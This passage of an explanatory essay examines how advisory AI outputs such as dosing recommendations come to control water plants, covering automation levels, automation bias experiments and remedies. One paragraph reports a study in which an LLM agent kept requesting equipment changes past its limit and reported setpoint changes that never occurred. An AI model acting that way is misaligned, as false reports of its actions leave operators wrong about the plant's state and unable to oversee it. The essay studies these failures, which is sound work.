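# How advisory AI outputs acquire unintended authority in downstream control systems

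## What an advisory output is and how it reaches the controls

An advisory output is a recommendation, score, ranking or summary that a computer system produces to inform a decision someone else will make. For example, a model at a waterworks recommends a chlorine dose, another ranks a maintenance crew's jobs for the week, and a language model summarizes a case file for the official who will rule on it. Authority here means what a message is allowed to cause without a further decision by someone else. Designers give advisory outputs little or no authority, but in practice the advice sometimes determines what the plant or office does, although nobody decided that it should.

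The advice acts through a control system, meaning the equipment, software and staff that turn decisions into physical or administrative action. In industry, the equipment is part of operational technology, the programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world, from building ventilation to railways. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three ways to configure such a system. In an open loop, established settings determine the output. In a closed loop, the system measures its own output and corrects itself to hold an objective. In manual mode, people control everything. Advice can enter under any of these configurations, since somebody or something has to choose the settings and the objectives.

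### One recommendation, from model to pump

An imaginary plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of river water an hour and doses it with 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre. That dose is the setpoint, the target value for an automatic controller. The controller multiplies the setpoint by the flow to set the pump's feed rate, which is 2.0 kilograms of chlorine an hour. Too little chlorine lets microbes survive, while too much wastes money and leaves more chemical by-products in the water. After heavy rain turns the river murky, a model recommends 2.4 milligrams per litre. If that becomes the setpoint, the pump will feed 2.4 kilograms an hour.

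*Utilizing Intelligent O&M to Harness Machine Learning* (Registe and Rickermann, 2024) describes how software calculates the chlorine dose at two American wastewater plants, Agua Nueva and Wilmington, which disinfect treated sewage, not drinking water. A statistical model estimates the risk that bacteria will exceed the permitted level, given the dose, contact time, acidity, temperature and wind speed. A second model forecasts the flow from weather and plant data. The software then estimates the dose required and the chlorine that will remain downstream. The engineers aimed for a probability of exceedance as close to zero as the data allowed. That aim is reasonable, but it is also a choice about how much risk to accept at what cost, and it is already built into the dose the operator sees. The advice gains some authority at this point because nobody later in the process will reconsider that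 choice unless they know it was made.

Next, software writes a message. Registe and Rickermann describe turning the models into "simple human readable recommended actions". Simple messages are useful on a night shift, but they can omit reasons for doubt. An operator might question "The model estimates 2.1 to 2.7, using a turbidity sensor that needs calibration", whereas "Increase chlorine to 2.4" could have come from the shift supervisor. The two messages differ largely in their provenance label, which is the information attached to a message that identifies who or what produced it, from what evidence, and with what authority.

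The message then joins others waiting for an operator's attention. At Wilmington, an operator's phone receives eight notifications a day, timed to match the operator's rounds, according to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, an article by two engineers at Jacobs, the firm behind these tools. Another plant might show the advice on the control-room screen beside the alarms. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a set of training slides from the automation company, quotes the international standard IEC 62682, under which an alarm indicates a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Even "pump stopped" should not appear as an alarm if the pump stopped as part of normal operation. A suggestion to trim the chlorine dose would rarely qualify, but if it appears in the alarm list, operators are expected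 to respond to it as promptly as to an alarm.

The operator watching the process can accept the recommendation, change it or refuse it. How real that choice is depends on what the operator can check. Wastewater Digest reports that laboratory results for bacteria at Wilmington take one to three days, and that operators had long dosed high to be safe. The model does not remove this delay, so an operator who doubts a recommendation has only experience and a few instrument readings to judge it by, and will not learn whether the doubt was justified until the results arrive. Accepting is also easier, because it takes one tap and working out a different dose takes longer. The software records how often operators accept, so a manager can see a refusal more easily than the reason for it.

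The controller is the last step. *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models* (Martinez, Registe and Rickermann, 2025) covers 15 models at eight wastewater and drinking-water plants. The data link runs one way, out of the plant, so a person has to enter the advice into the controls. This is a strong barrier against a model acting directly, but it doesn't limit the authority of a number once someone has typed it in. A controller holds a dose of 2.4 the same way whether an engineer calculated it or a model estimated it, and the plant's records then show 2.4 as the dose in use. Developers train these models on a plant's own history. If they later retrain on records that include accepted advice, the model's earlier recommendations are treated as evidence of what the plant normally does.

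Some newer systems let the model issue commands that change setpoints. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports 14 live runs in which an agent built on a large language model adjusted equipment that regulates air temperature and humidity. Every change had to pass through a safety layer, which refused 25 of the 61 commands it received, including 15 that named a setpoint the run did not allow. The researchers stopped one run after five refusals in a row, because the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up its cumulative limit. The safety layer enforced the limits on commands, but no similar limit applied to the agent's reports. In at least four runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that had not happened. In one of them, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the equipment. Anyone who relied on those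 reports to plan the next step would have been wrong about the state of the plant. A NIST guide lists inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents a plant may face, since it can lead them to take inappropriate action. The guide is mainly about security, but false information can lead operators to the same wrong actions when nobody intended to deceive them.

### Priority and authority

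Priority and authority are easy to confuse along this path. Priority is the order in which messages or tasks get attention, while authority concerns what a message may cause. The alarm standards define only priority. In IEC 62682, as ABB quotes it, alarm priority indicates "the urgency of response", which depends on how serious the consequences are and how much time remains. EEMUA's *Alarm Priority*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the ranking of alarms by severity and response time. Neither definition covers what an alarm is permitted to cause. A gas alarm at the top of the screen may leave every valve where it was until someone acts. A pressure switch that trips a pump stops it without anyone's approval, though the switch may never appear in an operator's list.

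The distinction is clear in principle but weakens when people can't give every item their attention. If a crew can finish only ten of the forty jobs on its list this week, the ranking determines which thirty wait, although its designers may have thought of it as a convenience. No one gave the list the power to cancel an inspection, but it acquired something close to that power because nobody reads as far as item thirty-one. At the chlorine plant, a recommendation ranked high could likewise be carried out with little thought, and one ranked low could lapse without anyone having refused it.

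### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have had a vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) deals with remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where a person on the surface cannot steer every movement. It describes ten levels of dividing the work, paraphrased below.

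| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
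| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether the human should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone |

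A system that recommends a chlorine setpoint is at level 3 or 4 if the operator has to type the value into the controls, and at level 5 if the "accept" button writes it there directly. At all three levels, the recommendation is advice in the ordinary sense.

The step from 5 to 6 matters most for unintended authority because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the operator misses ten messages while out on the site. At level 5 the dose stays where it was, but at level 6 all ten changes go ahead, including any that are wrong. The operator's formal power looks much the same in both cases, and a vendor could describe either system as keeping a human in the loop. But to use a veto, a person has to notice the message, understand it, and respond before the time runs out. Published versions of the list differ on how much time that is. The original gave the human plenty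 of time to stop the action, while the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in 2000 allows a restricted time to veto. In software, the difference between approval and veto can be a single setting that determines what the system does with a recommendation nobody has answered after fifteen minutes. An engineer might add that setting to clear a backlog of stale messages and raise the system by a level without regarding it as a decision about authority. From level 7 upward, the human can only respond to what has already happened.

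A single ladder describes most systems poorly because they automate some parts of a task more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. At the imaginary plant, instruments collect turbidity and temperature readings automatically, a model uses them to estimate risk, and software proposes the dose. Only the last stage, changing the setpoint, requires a person. Many systems sold as advisory are also heavily automated at every stage except the last.

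The stages also show where authority can build up before a system produces anything resembling a recommendation. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes how the South Korean state water company sorts raw water into ten types, such as high turbidity, heavy rainfall and excessive algae, and matches models to the type of water. The software's classification therefore determines much of the choice of dose, and a person who reviewed only the final figure would not be checking that classification. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The levels work better as a description than as a scale, because they record how a system is designed to divide the work without recording how people use it.

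### Intended and effective authority

Intended authority is the level of authority that the designers or the rules gave an output. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for judging the advice that language models give in industrial plants, specifies it explicitly. In the advisory setting, a model may explain, prioritise, recommend a check or suggest that someone more senior look at the problem, but it may not issue a direct change to the plant as an executable instruction. In the supervised setting, it may propose bounded corrective actions for a person to approve. In the constrained autonomous setting, it may propose actions within a predefined operating envelope, with safety gates as hard limits. By this standard, a message to raise the chlorine dose to 2.4, with a button to accept it, looks more like supervised control than advice, even if the supplier calls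 it advisory.

Under the framework, a model's authority may narrow during an episode, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but it cannot widen because the model claims that a broader action is necessary. A correct diagnosis does not widen it either. A model that correctly identifies a cooling failure and then proposes a step beyond its role fails the check outright, however well it scores elsewhere. One test case requires the model to escalate the problem because direct action would exceed its role. The release covers two plant profiles, and Misra and colleagues state that it does not establish whether the framework suits the people who would use it. It tests what a model proposes but not what an operator will do with the proposal.

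That second matter is effective authority, which is how far an output changes what is done in practice. It is hard to detect when the advice is right. If a model recommends 2.4 and the operator sets 2.4, the operator may have deferred to the model or reached the same figure independently, and the records look identical. Wrong advice makes it easier to tell deference from independent agreement, provided there is some way to know what the operator would have done alone.

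An illustration with invented numbers makes the measure concrete. A model issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Operators follow 40 of those 50. Without advice, they would have made the same error in 5 of the 50 cases. The calculation is

effective authority = 40/50 − 5/50 = 80% − 10% = 70 percentage points.

Operators made 40 errors with the bad advice and would have made 5 without it, so the advice changed a net 35 of 50 outcomes for the worse. The number of changed outcomes would be slightly higher if the advice prevented any of those 5 errors. People tend to forget to subtract the errors that operators would have made anyway. If operators would have made 38 of the 40 errors unaided, the case is hard and the model caused few of them.

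The overall acceptance rate reveals almost none of this. Consider two imaginary plants that receive the same 1,000 recommendations.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 950) | 910 | 945 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 50) | 40 | 5 |
| Overall acceptance | 95% | 95% |
| Same errors without advice (of 50) | 5 | 5 |
| Effective authority over wrong advice | 70 points | 0 points |

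Both managers would report a 95% acceptance rate. Operators at Plant B catch nearly all the bad advice and make no more of these errors than they would alone, while operators at Plant A act on most of the bad advice. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, operators with a 95% acceptance rate could have followed all of the wrong ones or none. Only very high rates narrow that range. At 99%, operators have refused just ten recommendations, so they must have followed at least 40 of the 50 wrong ones. Even this calculation requires the error rate, which a plant may not know.

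The water industry nevertheless reports how often operators accept advice. Martinez and colleagues report that operators accepted 54% of all recommendations across their eight plants, with estimated savings of $1.5 million. Wastewater Digest cites acceptance rates of about 40% in the early period at Woonsocket, Rhode Island, and "nearly 100%" for chlorine doses at a plant in Pima County, Arizona, and treats rising adoption as a sign of growing trust. The Arizona plant cut its disinfection chemical by 49% and met its permit throughout, which is decent evidence that the advice was good, but it doesn't show what would happen if the advice were bad. Operators who have accepted nearly every recommendation have had little practice in refusing one. None of these accounts reports how often operators followed wrong advice. A plant could estimate this by asking operators to write down their own dose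 before they see the model's, or by planting known errors in a simulator.

High effective authority is a fault only when it exceeds the intended level, because the plant's safeguards, training and lines of responsibility were built for that level.

### Rival explanations

The cause of the gap is disputed. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency of operators to follow a machine's cue instead of checking other evidence. If that is the main cause, the gap should persist however the plant arranges its screens, but shrink when operators commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Another explanation is that the queue causes the gap, because operators respond sensibly to whatever a list shows them. If so, moving the recommendation out of the alarm list should help more than warning operators about their biases.

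When the label identifying advice as a machine's is lost, people further along don't know its source, so they cannot be deferring to a machine. If this is the cause, the gap should widen with each handover between people or programs. The organisation can also be a cause. A plant makes the advice close to compulsory when it sets a target for adoption, cuts the staff who could check a dose, or asks for written reasons only when an operator refuses. Even a sceptical operator with a well-labelled message will then tend to comply. These causes can act together, but they call for different remedies, and a plant that picks the wrong one may spend its money on training when it needed to change a default.

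Some people reject the premise. They argue that if the model doses better than the operator, the plant should openly give it the authority and engineer the limits properly, since a nominal human decision adds little but delay. Shin contrasts operators who took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality with software that analyses the data in real time and doses automatically. K-water has introduced the approach at 43 plants. After visiting the company's Hwaseong plant, A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian water utilities, noted that human involvement in the chemical doses calculated by AI was minimal. The Korean firm SK ecoplant announced a similar move in August 2024. Its AI had previously only suggested how to run water-treatment facilities and incinerators, but would now decide and act without operator intervention, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant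 "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Shin promises "zero human error" but gives no rate for the model's own errors, so the comparison is incomplete. But this kind of authority is at least explicit, so an engineer can test it and a regulator can object to it.

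## The view that operators defer to the machine

The oldest explanation for the unintended authority of advice is psychological. People who work with a machine that is usually right gradually stop checking it, so its advice determines the outcome even though it is still formally only advice. On this view, the imaginary waterworks doses at 2.4 milligrams per litre because an operator assumed the number was sound and tapped "accept". No one changed a procedure or a permission, so an audit of the plant's rules would find nothing wrong.

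Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have tested this explanation since the early 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. Their experiments can measure effective authority directly by giving one group advice known to be wrong and comparing its decisions with those of a second group that does the same task without the advice.

### Errors of commission and omission

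Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. Suppose a fouled sensor reports clear water during a flood, the model recommends a lower dose, and the operator enters it even though the river is visibly brown. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the model might not account for ammonia, which uses up chlorine, so no message appears as the ammonia reading climbs, and an operator who used to check that reading every hour no longer does. Omissions leave little trace in a plant's records because software can count the recommendations an operator accepted, but not the problems for which it made no recommendation.

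Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias by what the person knew. In weak automation bias, the person acts on the machine's cue, or on the lack of one, without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In strong automation bias, the person is aware of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Making people open a second screen may correct the weak form, but it does little for someone who has read the screen and still trusts the machine more. Some cases fit neither description, because people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes pilots in simulator studies who justified shutting down an engine by recalling several indications of a fire, none of which had been present.

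Both definitions require that contrary evidence be available to the operator, so many bad decisions don't count as bias. At Wilmington, laboratory results come too late to check a dose, so an operator who accepts a dose that proves too low has made a mistake without showing bias.

### The engine-fire experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which compared paper and electronic checklists in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Twelve two-pilot airline crews flew the same flights, four with each of three checklists. One checklist was on paper, and another was electronic and required a pilot to touch every item on a screen. The third automatically sensed the state of about 70% of the items and showed the completed ones in green, so pilots had to deal only with the rest. Just after the last take-off, a fire warning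 lit up for nine seconds and went out. Both engines were losing performance, the right much more than the left, and the crew had to decide what to do about them.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues' account, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The automated checklist's effective authority, measured as the difference between these rates, was 50 percentage points.

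The sample is very small, however. Only four crews used each checklist, so 75% against 25% means three crews against one. If the checklist had made no difference and four of those eight crews were going to err anyway, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction about one time in four. The experiment is better evidence that professional crews can make the error than of how often they make it. All twelve crews landed safely.

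Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. They concluded that making a procedure more automatic discourages people from gathering information, whether they perform the steps from memory or rely on a display that reports the aircraft's state. A pilot working from memory isn't deferring to a computer, so part of what looks like deference may be the ordinary effect of routine.

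### A larger test with students

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a larger experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events across eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

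About half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right, so the correct policy was to believe a gauge whenever it disagreed with the aid.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
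|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid announced correctly: right responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid missed: noticed anyway | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction: error avoided | 2.08 | about 6 |
| Total out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" follows from the other figures in its column, since students without an aid could not obey its instructions. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it failed to announce, against 3% for students working alone, so its silence had an effective authority of 38 points. Its wrong instructions had about 65 points. Only one student avoided all six errors of commission, and nearly a quarter made all six. (Skitka at one point puts the aided students' accuracy on the six missed events at 65%, but the average number missed implies 59%.)

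Students still did better with the aid than without it. They gained about 11 events where it was right and lost about 6 where it failed. If people continued to behave the same way, the aid would have to fail on roughly one event in five before its harm cancelled its benefit. This calculation counts every error equally. No waterworks would do that, because one missed chlorine failure can outweigh a year of slightly better doses. But the calculation explains why an organisation that watches only average performance will be pleased with an aid even when people follow two-thirds of its errors.

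These students did not overestimate the aid either. It announced 94 of the 100 events, and they guessed that it had announced about 81%. They already knew that the machine made mistakes, so a warning about this would not have given them new information.

### Why people stop checking

Saving effort may explain the result if belief in the machine does not. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast an account in which people use the machine's cue as a shortcut to save mental effort with one in which they trust the machine too much. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a widely used synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, traces both complacency and automation bias to overtrust. The evidence suggests that each account holds in different conditions. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe the work of Skitka's group, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience when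 all the data were easy to see, but mattered much less than attention when the data took effort to find. For example, an operator who sees a turbidity reading on the same screen as a conflicting recommendation needs a reason to disbelieve the reading before following the recommendation, whereas one who has to walk to the filter house for the reading may follow the recommendation simply because they are too busy to check.

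Past reliability makes it more tempting to rely on an aid without checking it. If an aid is right 94 times in 100, someone who checks every message will find nothing wrong 94 times. Each of those checks makes the next seem less worthwhile, so the better the model becomes, the sooner a sensible person stops checking. A run of good recommendations encourages people to accept the next one, which leads to errors of commission, while a run of timely alerts teaches them that no alert means no problem, which leads to errors of omission. Experience does not reliably protect against either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong computer advice reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience, with the least experienced more inclined to follow it. They also cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omissions than inexperienced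 ones.

Workload is often blamed, since a person who is also steering has less attention for gauges, but the evidence is mixed. Students with the aid in Skitka's experiment steered no better than the others and found the task just as difficult, so whatever attention they saved on the gauges did not visibly improve their steering. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias in people with only one task to do, such as looking for cancer in medical images. Time pressure has a clearer effect. According to Mosier, pilots who met conflicting information normally took longer, consulted more sources and double-checked, but when they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched much less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate. A hurried operator is therefore likely to accept a wrong dose that they would have questioned with more time.

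In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). The correlations don't establish that the feeling came first, since students who had stopped watching might afterwards have described the job as the machine's. Mosier reports that pilots who felt more personally accountable for their dealings with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

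Skitka found that adding a second person to the task did not reduce errors of either kind. In this follow-up experiment, 144 students used the same aid either alone or in pairs, with the second member of each pair told to help monitor while doing multiplication problems. Skitka cites earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as people working alone. A second signature on the chlorine dose may do little if each signer assumes that the other has checked the river's condition or that the model has accounted for it.

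The form of the advice matters too. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. "Increase chlorine to 2.4" recommends a specific action and gives no indication of confidence. Mosier adds that designers who simplify a display often hide the data needed to retrace how the system reached its result.

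This explanation doesn't cover every error. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so on their account an analyst who has seconds to approve each case isn't biased. Alberdi (2009), in a review of computer alerts that includes a case from health care, warns that the term "over-reliance" can misname the cause of omissions. The term leads managers towards training and new procedures, which don't address every cause.

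### Control rooms and language models

An experiment closer to the waterworks gives the deference view less support. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 people (mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff) each handle three equipment failures of increasing difficulty in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had paper procedures and unranked alarms, another had paper procedures and ranked alarms, and a third had procedures on the screen. The fourth group also had an AI system that suggested what to do.

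Many people in the fourth group used the on-screen procedures they already understood instead of the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Several did not immediately notice its suggestions. People who tried to follow both the AI and the procedure sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then tended to abandon the AI. Participants also neglected human advice. When a supervisor told them in the hardest scenario to concentrate on the reactor alarm, none attended to it alone.

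None of the three scenarios depended on a wrong recommendation from the AI, so they can't be used to calculate its effective authority. But the pattern fits poorly with a theory of general deference, because these people had a familiar alternative on the same screen and mostly preferred it. The exception was the person short of time, who may also be the least able to check the AI's recommendation.

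Language models can also produce more work than their overseers have time to read. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked grades that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given to student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the model was likely to make, to concentrate on borderline cases, or to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. There is no reason to expect the model to make more errors on the tests that people enjoy grading.

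The workshops were meant to find out what overseers need, so they give no rate of missed errors. They do show that people can know they are checking badly. The participants weren't complacent about the grades, but they didn't have enough time to do the task properly, and each had to decide which answers to leave unread.

### People also ignore sound advice

In five experiments published in 2015 as *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this tendency coexists with automation bias. The acceptance rates from water treatment suggest that operators at the eight plants were also turning down some good advice, unless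 nearly half of the advice was bad.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of how often people defer to AI. It reanalysed ten data sets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were doctors looking for skin cancer or for lesions in the colon, and others were lay people judging whether a video was fake, a news headline true or an offender likely to be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

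Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates two abilities that these percentages mix together. One is discrimination, written d′, which is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The other is bias, written c, which is how willing the person is to take advice of any quality. Both come from the rate of following right advice (the hit rate) and the rate of following wrong advice (the false-alarm rate), after the function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve:

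d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½ [z(0.34) + z(0.20)] = 0.63

These values are calculated as if the pooled percentages described one typical person, which is a simplification. A d′ of zero would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. At 0.43, someone with no bias either way would sort good advice from bad correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The positive c means that people leaned towards refusing advice. Berger and colleagues also conclude from their fuller analysis that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and take too little advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are.

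Their figures also show how much authority the advice had, measured here by the accuracy people lost when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people who did not. Skitka's students lost 38 points of accuracy when the aid gave no prompt and about 65 when it gave wrong instructions. The tasks differ in too many ways for a single cause to explain the whole gap, but one notable difference is whether people formed their own opinion. A person judging a skin lesion has to look at it, and so forms an opinion that the advice has to change. Skitka's students were busy steering, and many probably had no opinion about a gauge until the aid supplied one. If this reading is correct, advice gains the most authority when people have no judgment of their own, and rather little when it has to compete with one.

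### Deciding before seeing the advice

The obvious remedy is to have operators form their own judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an online experiment in which 199 people made decisions about the nutrients in meals. It compared ordinary AI advice and explanations with cognitive forcing, its term for designs that interrupt quick acceptance. One design required people to decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a serious drawback in a workplace where operators can complain or find a way round the screen.

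Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also reduce accuracy. In at least two of the data sets that Berger and colleagues used, on fake videos and on rearrest, people gave their own answer before the AI's appeared. Across all ten, people clung to their initial answers, right or wrong. Committing to a dose of 2.0 before the model recommends 2.4 protects the operator against accepting 2.4 when it is wrong, but also makes it harder to accept when it is right.

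The extra time depends on how often advice arrives. At Wilmington's pace of eight notifications a day, writing down a dose first would take a few minutes. With hundreds of items a shift, people would soon write whatever number let them continue. The 2021 experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts, because none of its participants had to use the design for months.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two gentler forms of friction. A reflection machine prompts users to reconsider their reasons, and a defeater presents grounds for doubting the recommendation. They offer both as design ideas and do not test them. A defeater could suit the chlorine plant, since a message such as "the turbidity sensor is overdue for calibration" gives the operator something specific to check.

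### Explanations

Explanations are popular because they require little effort from anyone. The system gives reasons for its output, highlights the words or image regions that influenced it, or shows similar cases, and the user is supposed to notice when the reasons are poor.

Berger and colleagues examined 16 conditions with explained advice, covering a further 50,390 decisions. They expected that explanations might help people tell good advice from bad or make them more willing to take it, but found no clear pattern of either. Explained advice was no better than plain advice for expert dermatologists judging skin cancer. A fluent explanation that the reader cannot test can even make wrong advice more persuasive.

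These conditions all came from experiments, mostly on reviews of beer, books and hotels, so they are weak evidence about explanations that an operator could check by looking at an instrument. Mosier's complaint about buried data suggests that such explanations should be tested separately. An explanation such as "Dose raised because turbidity is 40" lets the operator compare the figure with the gauge. A chart of how much each of twelve inputs contributed to the result takes longer to read and contains less that the operator can check against an instrument.

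### Training

Skitka's experiment with pairs also tested three remedies that managers commonly choose. One group was told only that they could check the aid. Another was told that they must check every instruction. A third was told the same and was also briefed on errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the participants in each group also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

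Students who had been told only that they could check made an average of 3.84 errors of commission out of six opportunities. Those told they had to check made 3.31, too small a difference to rule out chance. Those given the briefing made 2.59. The word "Verify" had no effect. It appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so students could not tell from it which ones needed verifying.

A one-third reduction in errors is worth the little effort the briefing takes. But students who had just heard the error described still made it more than four times in ten, and the briefing did nothing for errors of omission. A plausible reason is that an instruction from the aid can remind people of the briefing, but when the aid is silent, nothing prompts them to recall it. Participants completed the experiment in one session, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect fades. Parasuraman and Manzey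 were more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

Training with known-wrong cases goes further than a lecture because people practise catching errors. It might also help with omissions if instructors sometimes disable the model's alerts without warning and see who notices the ammonia. The likely drawback is that operators will accept less of the model's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err, and participants in the formaldehyde simulator stopped relying on the AI after conflicts that were only apparent. A course full of planted errors may therefore leave operators suspicious of a model that is right 19 times in 20. A sensible course would include plenty of cases in which the surprising recommendation is correct, and would score people both on accepting wrong advice and on rejecting correct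 advice.

### Combining independent judgments

The most radical remedy is to stop showing people the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

If all the judgments are statistically independent, the accuracy is easy to work out. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. The procedure gets a case right when the first person and the AI are both right, or when just one of them is right and the second person is right as well:

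accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

With h and a both at 80%, this gives 64% + 12.8% + 12.8% = 89.6%, compared with 80% for either alone. Real cases are less favorable, because those that fool an AI often fool people too. In the ten data sets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Applying the reported averages to 1,000 cases gives a rough comparison with ordinary advice.

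| Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Correct with ordinary advice | Correct with independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (210) | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right (130) | 104 | 61 |
| Total (340) | 175 | 210 |

Berger and colleagues estimate from pooled data that the independent procedure improves accuracy by 4.45 percentage points over ordinary advice. Accuracy rose in every data set, though by only 0.2 points in one. The least accurate third of people gained 8 points and the most accurate third 1.9. When the AI explained its advice, the independent procedure still did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people working alone detected barely more often than chance, so they had little to add as tie-breakers.

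This method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people for that role, so a senior doctor would see only the cases on which a junior colleague and the AI disagree. They calculated these results by pairing answers that people had already given. There is therefore no evidence yet from a hospital or plant of what happens when the tie-breaker is busy, or learns that being called usually means the AI has disagreed with a colleague.

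The second row of the table shows that when the AI was wrong, the independent procedure was about 17 percentage points less accurate than a person working alone, while ordinary advice was about 5 points less accurate. A procedure meant to reduce deference thus roughly triples the effect of the AI's mistakes. It still succeeds on average because the AI is right far more often than it is wrong. On the reported averages, mistakes made when the AI is wrong would have to do about three times as much harm as other mistakes before ordinary advice became the better choice, and in drinking water they could well do that much.

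In this arrangement, the AI's output counts as a vote rather than advice, because a case is closed without further review whenever the first person agrees with it. An organisation could reasonably choose this, but it should record the vote as part of the AI's intended authority and set its safeguards to match. The method was built for yes-or-no questions, so a waterworks would also have to decide how close two doses must be to count as agreement. A night shift with one operator would have no second person to break a tie.

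## The view that alarm lists and work queues raise the rank of advice

Operators have to notice a recommendation before they can defer to it, and whether they notice it depends largely on where it appears. The rival explanation therefore attributes the advice's authority to the channel that carries it. On this view, people treat anything in an urgent list as urgent, whatever its source. The operator at the imaginary waterworks enters 2.4 because the recommendation flashed red between two real alarms, and trust in the model has little influence.

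Advice can gain authority in an alarm list, which interrupts people, or in a work list, such as a radiologist's queue of scans, which determines what they look at next. Overuse affects the two kinds of list very differently.

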